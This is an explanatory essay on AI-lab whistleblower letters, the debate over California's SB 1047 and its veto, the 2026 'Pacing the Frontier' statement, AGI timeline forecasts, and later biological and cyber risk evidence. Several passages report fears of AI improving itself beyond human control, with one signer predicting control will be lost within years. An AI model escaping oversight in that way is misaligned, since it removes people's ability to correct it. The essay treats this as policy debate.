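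Even a careful warning can do damage. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that people without a trusted way to report may publish too early and alert malicious actors to what a model can do. This danger is limited before the model is released, because outsiders can't use it. Once it is on sale, an attacker would learn from the same warning which product to try before the company had fixed it. A confidential channel would be most valuable then, and one respondent in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* recommended safe reporting channels for this reason.

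If the company does have an adequate channel, the employee has to use it first, and someone has to decide when it has failed. In an example Saunders offered, company policy allows 30 days for a response, none arrives, and the employee talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. Under that policy, the model in this case would have been public for 16 days before she could speak. The letter has no exception for emergencies, and it doesn't cover cases where the company replies in time but disagrees with the employee.

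Saunders thought that companies should not retaliate against employees who went public "claiming the process has failed". On that reading, the employee decides whether the process has failed, and she stays protected even if she is wrong. This is a weakness, but letting the company decide would be worse, because it could certify its own process as successful and never have to tolerate a disclosure.

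A law could give the decision to a judge, who would make it afterwards based on what the employee knew at the time. Federal rules protect employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that this would be hard to prove for powerful AI, because experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive. It describes a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The employee with the virus report could probably meet that test, but someone with only a general feeling that the company was moving too fast would struggle. The Right to Warn letter contains no such threshold, and almost any AI system "could cause harm" in Saunders's sense.

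### The dispute over trust

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI and later became its head of mission alignment, publicly told the signers that they were making a serious error. But *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes him as calling existential risk from AI "real, even if unlikely" and counting himself among the people who worry about it. He also agreed that whistleblower protection had to exist in some form.

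In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced at length, Achiam objected to the disclosure of confidential information, which he said could be "outright dangerous" however good the motive. He thought the signers wanted a policy that gave safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged fit, and that it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risk without confidential material. He said that company leaders had let employees worry about AI in public, and had even supported them, on the single condition that they kept the company's secrets. If safety staff reserved the right to break that condition, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Safety staff would then know less, and would be less able to stop a bad launch or warn anyone about it.

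Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed the letter, replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy, its rules for handling more capable models. Her reply shows that colleagues will put up with an internal critic, but not that they would be equally open with someone who might tell a newspaper what was said, which was Achiam's main worry.

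The letter's signatures are better evidence against him. It disclosed no secrets, so by his account any OpenAI employee could have signed it safely. Yet all four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they feared retaliation. They may have been too cautious, but they evidently believed they could be punished for more than breaching confidentiality.

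Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience, if he described it accurately, suggests that the signers were right to be careful. OpenAI fired him from its superalignment team in April 2024. By his account, he had given the board a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage, and human resources formally warned him for it. He said he was later told that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. The official reason was a leak. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential, and OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, which he said was already public. This is only his account, although Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave it. The case bears on Achiam's argument because a rule against sharing secrets is only as clear as the company's definition of a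 secret. It also helps explain why the signers wanted a channel to people outside the company as well as to the board.

Mowshowitz supported the letter's other demands but thought the one about retaliation went too far. He rejected the phrase "carte blanche", since the signers accepted that employees should use an adequate channel first. But he doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate against someone who had published its secrets, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He preferred something closer to civil disobedience, where an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences if the danger is grave enough. He called this a duty to warn instead of a right to warn.

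His approach would discourage frivolous leaks, because people rarely ruin themselves over a minor complaint, but it would also discourage serious warnings from people who can't afford to lose their savings. Saunders and Ziegler answered that the aim was to get companies to create a procedure that people used. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI was unlikely to create one unless it faced consequences for failing to.

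Mowshowitz also suggested a compromise that treated firing, loss of equity and lawsuits separately. A company can reasonably refuse to keep showing its plans to someone who has published them, so a promise never to fire such a person is hard to believe. A promise not to sue them, or blacklist them elsewhere in the industry, is a much smaller concession, and he thought it a reasonable minimum. The signers had asked for more, but the compromise would have dealt with the worry Lessig's clients still had in June, that they could face a claim for damages if they spoke.

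## The two 2024 letters supporting California's SB 1047

California's legislature was considering SB 1047 while the Right to Warn signers were asking AI companies for promises. The bill would have made some of the industry's existing safety commitments legally binding. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote the August letter largely to rebut OpenAI's case against the bill, so the letter is hard to judge without knowing what the bill required and what OpenAI had said about it.

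### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 this meant models whose training used both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill applied to companies that further trained a covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Probably no model on sale in August 2024 was large enough to be covered, so the bill would first have affected the next generation. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

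Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime
- other harms of comparable severity.

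The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer would publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run its tests, keep records that would let others repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release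 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The attorney general could sue a developer, but could collect the largest penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the developer would have faced up to $20 million and then up to $60 million, plus damages. Courts could also order a developer to change its practices before anyone had been hurt. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would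 consider how good its protocol was, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols.

A careful developer might therefore have escaped liability even for a catastrophe. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) cited this as evidence that the bill was remarkably light. Companies would not need a licence or permission from a government agency to train or release a model, and would assess the risks themselves. The letter's four signers were the three scientists who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter and the lawyer who had represented that letter's signers.

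### Anthropic's part in the bill

Anthropic opposed the original version of the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties from a company whose precautions it thought inadequate, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own executives had spent months drafting its responsible scaling policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

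Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and share liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. It compared AI with laptops to explain why a developer should be liable for someone else's attack. A laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*, the committee passed the bill on 15 August with significant amendments, which Wiener had proposed partly in response to Anthropic. Anthropic got roughly half of what it wanted.

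| Anthropic's request in July | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Yes, though an existing agency and a new nine-member board received some of its powers |
| Much narrower enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly: the largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but courts could still issue orders earlier |
| The quality of a company's protocol as a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
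| No rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | Yes |
| No identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies | No |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | No, the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the company's protocol | No, the protection stayed broader |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a letter signed by Amodei. He wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He thought it a major improvement that companies would have to be honest about their protocols. At the time, he wrote, nothing prevented them from misleading the public about these or their test results. He still worried about court orders before any harm, unclear rules for auditors and whistleblower protections that people could abuse. Tech.co reported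 that Anthropic supported the bill, but Amodei set out pros and cons and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

### OpenAI's case against the bill

OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions. He opposed the bill for these reasons:

- The federal government should regulate frontier models. A "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken America's position against China.
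- Chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and the expertise is in federal agencies. If states competed for the same few experts, everyone would end up with too few.
- Washington was already acting, through an executive order, voluntary commitments from the companies and several bills in Congress.
- Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Kwon also quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California."

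Kwon thought states should focus on narrower problems such as biased hiring software and deepfakes, and on helping to build data centres and power plants.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board only to say that a state shouldn't be in charge of such things. OpenAI had been talking to Wiener's staff for several months, so it may have been more specific in private.

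### Which of the August letter's replies hold

Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI the next day, six days before the Assembly's final vote. They began with the dangers of AGI and a list of incidents at OpenAI, then said the company's complaints about the bill were "not constructive" and did not seem to be in good faith. The campaign for the bill posted their letter on its website under the title *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), dated 23 August.

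Saunders and Kokotajlo argued, with good reason, that the existing federal efforts and the bills OpenAI cited would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's own descriptions of the bills it had endorsed support their argument. One gave congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third dealt with AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a company to test a model.

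California could also act while leaving room for Congress. As Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out, Congress could override a state law at any time by passing its own, and SB 1047 explicitly gave way to federal law where the two conflicted. Kwon's worry about a patchwork was more reasonable, since other states might write their own versions, and some did. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in a September 2026 press release, listed AI safety laws passed in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in 2026. According to the office, New York built on California's law, so the rules have probably diverged less than OpenAI feared, although Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors.

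Saunders and Kokotajlo did not reply separately to OpenAI's national security argument, which was probably its best. A state attorney general's office may not have people who understand biological weapons. Even Amodei accepted that in theory such risks "might be best handled at the federal level", though he feared that Congress would not act in time. He suggested that California could rely on federal guidance. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and reserved a seat on the new board for a weapons expert. Developers would also have run the tests themselves, so the state would have needed less expertise than Kwon implied.

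Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI and other developers had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. This was partly true, because sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic thought the bill's protocols were broadly similar to such frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the bill also required annual audits, 72-hour incident reports and compliance statements signed by an executive, which go well beyond publishing a framework.

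Making a promise legally binding also makes it more burdensome. When Anthropic found ambiguities in its scaling policy, it could rewrite the policy. Under SB 1047, a developer that made a material change would have had to publish the new version within 30 days, and might later have had to defend it in court. A company could intend to keep its promises and still not want a judge to interpret them. Saunders and Kokotajlo said OpenAI's opposition to the bill raised questions about how strong its commitments were. They were right, but the opposition doesn't show that OpenAI meant to break those commitments.

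Their case for enforcement is still good, because outsiders could not tell which companies were keeping their promises. SB 1047 would have had an auditor settle questions like Hilton's about OpenAI's testers. After the veto, Wiener said more bluntly that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public".

Saunders and Kokotajlo called fears of a mass exodus from California "contrived", because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever their offices were. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener made the same point and called the exodus claim a "tired argument". But Tech.co wrote that the bill covered only developers based in California.

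Tech.co was wrong, but the bill did not use the phrase "doing business in California" either. It defined a developer as anyone who trains a covered model and did not mention location, so its reach would have depended on the general rules about when a state can regulate an outside company. A company with millions of Californian customers would have been unlikely to escape the bill by moving its head office to Texas. An engineer's move there would not have changed her employer's duties either, which weakens Kwon's warning about talent. Start-ups might have worried that the state would later extend the rules to them, but nearly all were far below the $100 million threshold.

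A company could have avoided the bill by no longer offering its models to Californians, the second possibility Lofgren raised. Saunders and Kokotajlo said only that California was the best place in the world to do AI research, which is a reason to work there but not to sell there. Bengio and colleagues had a better answer, that it was absurd to expect large companies to withdraw from the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety testing.

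Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote that OpenAI had made the same threat about the European Union's AI Act, "but it didn't happen". In May 2023 Altman had said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft act, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. This was a good reason to discount OpenAI's next warning, but weaker evidence about how companies behave under strict rules. In August 2024 the act had been in force for only three weeks, and its duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. OpenAI has stayed in Europe since those duties took effect, so Saunders and Kokotajlo were right, though they had weaker evidence when they wrote.

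Newsom noted in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same number that day to argue that his veto was a setback for the whole world.

### The charge of bad faith

Saunders and Kokotajlo accused Altman of calling for regulation but opposing it once a bill was proposed. They quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", and recalled his May 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Licensing would have been a much heavier burden than SB 1047. Kwon could answer that OpenAI had clearly said it wanted federal rules. That position is consistent, but hard to reconcile with supporting "all regulation".

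*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* also praised Anthropic for raising specific concerns, asking for changes and then concluding that the bill was probably beneficial, whereas OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses." This contrast is fair on the public record. Anthropic had sent the legislature seven pages that went through the bill section by section, while Kwon proposed no amendments. The companies' existing policies don't explain the difference, since both already had frameworks resembling the bill's protocol.

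However, Saunders and Kokotajlo made Anthropic sound surer than it was. They quoted it as saying that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", but Amodei had written that it "likely presents" one, and only "for companies like ours". They also left out his statement that Anthropic was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs. They said they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but did not specify which. One was probably the narrower whistleblower clause, which would have weakened the part of the bill closest to the Right to Warn letter.

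### The September statement

The September statement appeared after both houses had passed the bill, when Newsom had three weeks left to sign or veto it. Its signers believed the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, and called SB 1047 "a meaningful step forward".

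The signers could speak with most authority about whether testing was feasible, because some of them had built or tested the models. Anthropic's experience supported the view that it was. By July the company had applied its scaling policy to two major product launches, and it considered the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train a covered model. But testing could be feasible in general without being feasible exactly as the bill required. Anthropic had complained that training can last for months, and that no company could list every test in reproducible detail before it started. The final bill still required a testing procedure in advance and records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. An employee could find that clause clumsy and still sign a statement calling the bill a "step forward".

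Whether the testing duty was appropriate is a policy question, on which laboratory experience counts for less. The Markup reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed the bill. Kwon had never claimed that testing was impossible. The statement was a better answer to the investors who, according to Bengio and colleagues, dismissed the bill's scenarios as science fiction.

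The most famous signer was Hinton, whom Axios listed as formerly of Google Brain, a research group that later became part of Google DeepMind. He signed as a former employee, though in June he had endorsed the Right to Warn letter as an outside scientist. Keele of xAI was unlikely to upset his employer by signing, because Elon Musk also backed the bill, but the 37 signers from companies that opposed it had more reason to worry. Some people signed anonymously, but Tech.co did not say how many of the 37 did.

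The counts of signers probably differ because they date from different times. The list probably opened with the 113 names that Tech.co reported and grew over the next three weeks to the "120+" that the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited on 29 September. Axios' "around 120" doesn't quite fit, because it dates from the first day, but it may have been rounded up. The sponsors also described all the signers as employees "at" frontier AI companies, though many had already left.

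### An accusation and an endorsement

Two people who had resigned from OpenAI signed the August letter by name and accused the company of specific failings. Readers could check some of the charges and OpenAI could deny them, which made the letter a useful answer to OpenAI. But it was easy to dismiss as the work of two unhappy former employees, and it offered no direct evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta.

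The September signers accused nobody, so an engineer at Google DeepMind could sign without revealing a secret or criticising a colleague, and a co-founder of Anthropic could sign beside people from three companies that opposed the bill. They could hardly have agreed on the August letter's list of charges, since most of them had never worked at OpenAI and could not vouch for what had happened there. But the statement was so general that a sceptical reader had nothing to investigate. Newsom could learn from it that the industry's staff were divided and that some of them thought the bill's central duties were practical, but not what any of them had seen.

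In their press release on the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors gave the number of September signers in a long list of supporters, between 77% of California voters and more than 100 youth leaders. They also offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees, including Saunders.

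## How soon the letters said dangerous systems could arrive

None of the three texts from 2024 gives a date for the arrival of dangerous AI. The September signers told Newsom that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", but did not define "soon". Two of the signers gave dates separately, Kokotajlo on the day the Right to Warn letter appeared and Saunders eight days after the September statement.

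### Timing claims in the four texts

| Text | Timing claim | How definite it is |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | None | The signers listed risks up to human extinction without saying when any of them might arise |
| August letter | AI companies "may create" systems that pose a risk of critical harms on the way to AGI | An order of events, but no date |
| August letter | Truly dangerous systems "have not yet been built" | Describes August 2024 |
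| August letter | Congress may not act "in the necessary window of time", a phrase from Anthropic | A deadline without a date |
| August letter | Advanced AI systems that pose extreme risks are "upcoming", a word from a 2024 paper in *Science* | No date |
| September statement | The most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" | "Soon" |
| 2026 statement | The leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" | "Close", and only as the companies' belief |

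*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter with 13 signers, makes a case that does not depend on when AGI arrives, because an agreement that silences an employee does the same damage whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had to convey more urgency in August, because they were explaining why California shouldn't wait for Congress. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they listed safety failures at OpenAI and wrote that these had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". They meant that the companies' safety processes would not cope once such systems existed. Kokotajlo also thought OpenAI was becoming less prepared. Four days after the letter, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left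 within several months.

Amodei had written about the "necessary window of time" a day earlier, and neither he nor the two former employees said when it would end. The bill's timetable gives a rough idea, since its yearly audits would have started in 2026. Someone who expected dangerous systems only in the 2040s would have had little reason to object to waiting a few years for a federal law.

### Forecasts by individual signers in 2024

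Kokotajlo gave the boldest forecast. He saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, the New York Times reported in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald. In his previous job at an AI safety organisation, he had thought AGI might arrive in 2050, but he brought the date forward after seeing how quickly AI was improving. OpenAI had asked him to forecast AI progress, so this was also a professional opinion.

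In *Written Testimony* for a Senate subcommittee on 17 September, Saunders (2024) said it was plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". His main evidence was o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, a better result than Saunders had achieved after training for it for years at school. He added that significant gaps remained.

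"Plausible" could mean almost any probability. In another remark, which Haggstrom quoted on his blog, Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance of something potentially catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. His estimate sounds much less confident than Kokotajlo's 50%, though the two men were not forecasting quite the same thing.

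The sources also defined AGI differently. The New York Times described it as a program that can do anything a human can. Saunders told the Senate that it meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is one of OpenAI's definitions, and the August letter used "generally smarter than humans". An AI system that did most office work but could not run a laboratory might meet Saunders's definition but not the New York Times's.

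Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, testified at the same hearing. A senator asked her whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, and she replied that it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, but she thought they might well be wrong, and then she was somewhat less concerned.

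Most AI researchers at the time expected a much longer wait. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited a survey in which researchers gave AI an even chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and all human labour only in the 2100s. Lawfare added that researchers who expected fast progress may have been more likely to answer, so the true average could be even later. The 2060 date now looks much too late. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, and METR's simple forecasting model puts the automation of more than 99% of AI research tasks in 2032, according to IFP, a technology policy think tank.

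### Kokotajlo's later revisions

Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster when he joined OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the post read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Astral Codex Ten's author helped write Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI limited what he could say in public, and the sequel never appeared while he worked there. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

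The group has since moved its dates in both directions. One of its main milestones is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone (the date he thinks it is equally likely to fall before or after) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly further.

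These dates aren't directly comparable with his 2024 forecast, because an Automated Coder is not AGI. But a system that could do anything a human can could presumably also replace programmers, so at the start of 2026 he must have expected AGI well after 2027. Several newspapers reported that he had postponed his predictions, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the articles contained substantial errors. He had moved his expected date later and then partly back, which is reasonable for a forecaster but would be awkward for a letter signed by a hundred people.

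### Why the joint texts left dates out

Saunders and Kokotajlo could both sign a statement that models "may soon pose severe risks", because "may" covers both a 10% chance and a 50% chance. If the September statement had said that AGI would probably arrive by 2027, Saunders might have had to refuse, as might many of the other signatories, most of whom presumably weren't forecasters and had no particular year in mind.

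A wrong date would also have damaged the credibility of unrelated claims. If Right to Warn had predicted AGI by 2027 and it had not arrived, OpenAI could have mocked all of it, even though the letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements would have been just as valid.

Current employees had an extra reason to be careful about giving dates, since a company's own expectations about AGI may be confidential. OpenAI had objected that the document Aschenbrenner shared included a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. If a group letter had given a date, readers would have had reason to ask whether it came from an internal plan, but a former employee speaking alone can call it a personal guess.

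The disadvantage is that legislators need to know roughly how long they have. A governor who expects dangerous systems in two years should probably accept a flawed bill, while a governor who expects them in twenty can wait for a better bill. The September signers could have published a range of their individual estimates alongside the joint text. The organisers of the 2026 statement did something similar by letting each signer add a comment.

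### The 2026 statement

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training further AI systems. If each generation helped to build the next one faster, progress could speed up a great deal. thezvi reproduced the full text, which is only a few sentences long and runs as follows:

1. AI could help to create a much better future, but this is not guaranteed.
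2. The leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".
3. It is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.
4. Society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
5. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.
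6. The US government should therefore support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan made this clear in her report on the statement, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) got this wrong in its headline and opening sentence, but quoted the statement accurately.

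The tools matter because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same. A regulator could check this within one country. Checking between the United States and China would require a way to verify what was happening in the other side's data centres, and IFP recommended developing the technology. The statement doesn't specify any tools or define "pace". IFP thought the word could cover many policies, and proposed one in which governments would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Companies that crossed them would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to new applications of existing AI.

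The timing claim is cautious. The signers said only that the companies believed they "could" be close. IFP dropped both qualifications when it summarised the claim as "Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI R&D". The statement is still good evidence of what the companies thought, because some of their most senior scientists signed it.

IFP noted that the signers gave no specific justification for their claims, and looked for evidence itself. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Some signers also described their own work in the comments that akrolsmir copied. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month and had significantly sped up his team's progress. A year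 earlier, his colleague Alex Cloud wrote code himself and used Claude for suggestions. He no longer writes code, and instead gives Claude general instructions and has it run the experiments.

The claim that automation might be close has fairly good support, but its effects are less certain. IFP pointed out that fully automated research might only maintain the current pace of progress, for example if the companies ran short of useful data. The signers themselves admitted that the acceleration was hard to predict.

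### Dates in the signers' comments

On the day of publication, 70 signers had left public comments. About half a dozen of them gave some indication of time.

| Signer | Forecast in July 2026 | Years it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, Anthropic | People inside the companies debate whether AI will be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four" | 2028 or 2030 |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Many experts think it plausible that AI will start improving itself explosively within two years | By 2028 |
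| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Faster AI research could make the pace of progress dangerous over "the next couple years" | About 2028 |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Many researchers think it plausible that AI will repeatedly improve itself within the next few years | Not specific |
| Mathieu Lariviere, Meta | The next five years are "the critical window" | By 2031 |
| Michael Tontchev, Meta | Superhuman AI is likely within 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

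The anonymous comment is the most alarming because its writer was sure that control would be lost and unsure only of when. But one person can't speak for several companies, and other comments contradict this one. Hadfield, who also worked at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a hurried one during a crisis. An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking abilities, and worried more that ordinary models could attack badly protected hospitals.

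Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that frontier AI companies were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, but he gave no number. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, thought the risks of self-improving AI had already arrived. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that people who signed the same text disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam, who had told the Right to Warn signers they were making a serious error, signed this time but hoped that any new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

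Tontchev's comment described three to ten years as "very soon", which helps to interpret the older letters. People who work on AI safety evidently sometimes use "soon" for anything within a decade, whereas a reader in Sacramento in 2024 might have taken it to mean the following year.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. He welcomed the 2026 statement but called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He went through it clause by clause in a response that thezvi quoted at length.

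Soares disliked the opening most. He wrote that experts were divided between those who saw a 2–20% chance of AI destroying civilisation and those who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would start a joint statement by saying it could dramatically improve people's commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, because the public would think of models breaking out of tests and hacking companies, while many signers meant human extinction. He believed security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that had improved themselves far beyond human ability.

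He proposed saying that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." thezvi preferred this sentence but thought, probably rightly, that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee who was proud to have signed, said publicly that she was "not in favor of stopping".

Soares's criticism accurately describes the text. The Right to Warn letter explicitly mentioned human extinction in 2024, as did a 2023 statement whose signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2026 letter left the word out, although some signers were blunter in their comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the attempt to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". Soares had few objections to the letter's claim about timing. He called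 the sentences on automated research "solid", apart from a few hedging words, and was glad that so many signers agreed with them. The 2026 letter was vaguer than the 2023 statement about how bad things could get, but more specific about what might cause the trouble and when.

### Biological weapons since 2024

More than two years have passed since the September statement, so readers can now check how far the two risks it named, biological weapons and cyberattacks, have developed.

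Evidence about biological weapons began to appear within days. Saunders told the Senate on 17 September 2024 that o1 was the first system to show steps towards this risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The danger was limited, since experts can presumably do much of that planning themselves.

A model that helps novices is more worrying, because there are far more novices than experts. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. The safeguards included filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, though it had no definitive evidence that the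 system could help a novice to cause severe biological harm. California's expert working group, quoted in a state Senate press release, found in 2025 that evidence of AI contributing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from novices had grown within a few months.

According to IFP, by 2026 models could design working viral genomes and clearly outperform human virologists at answering troubleshooting questions about complex laboratory procedures. Growing a virus is harder than answering such questions because it also takes equipment, materials and practice, but troubleshooting is one of the things a novice would otherwise need an expert for.

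### Cyberattacks since 2024

The evidence on cyberattacks came later but is stronger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, Altman announced the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026).

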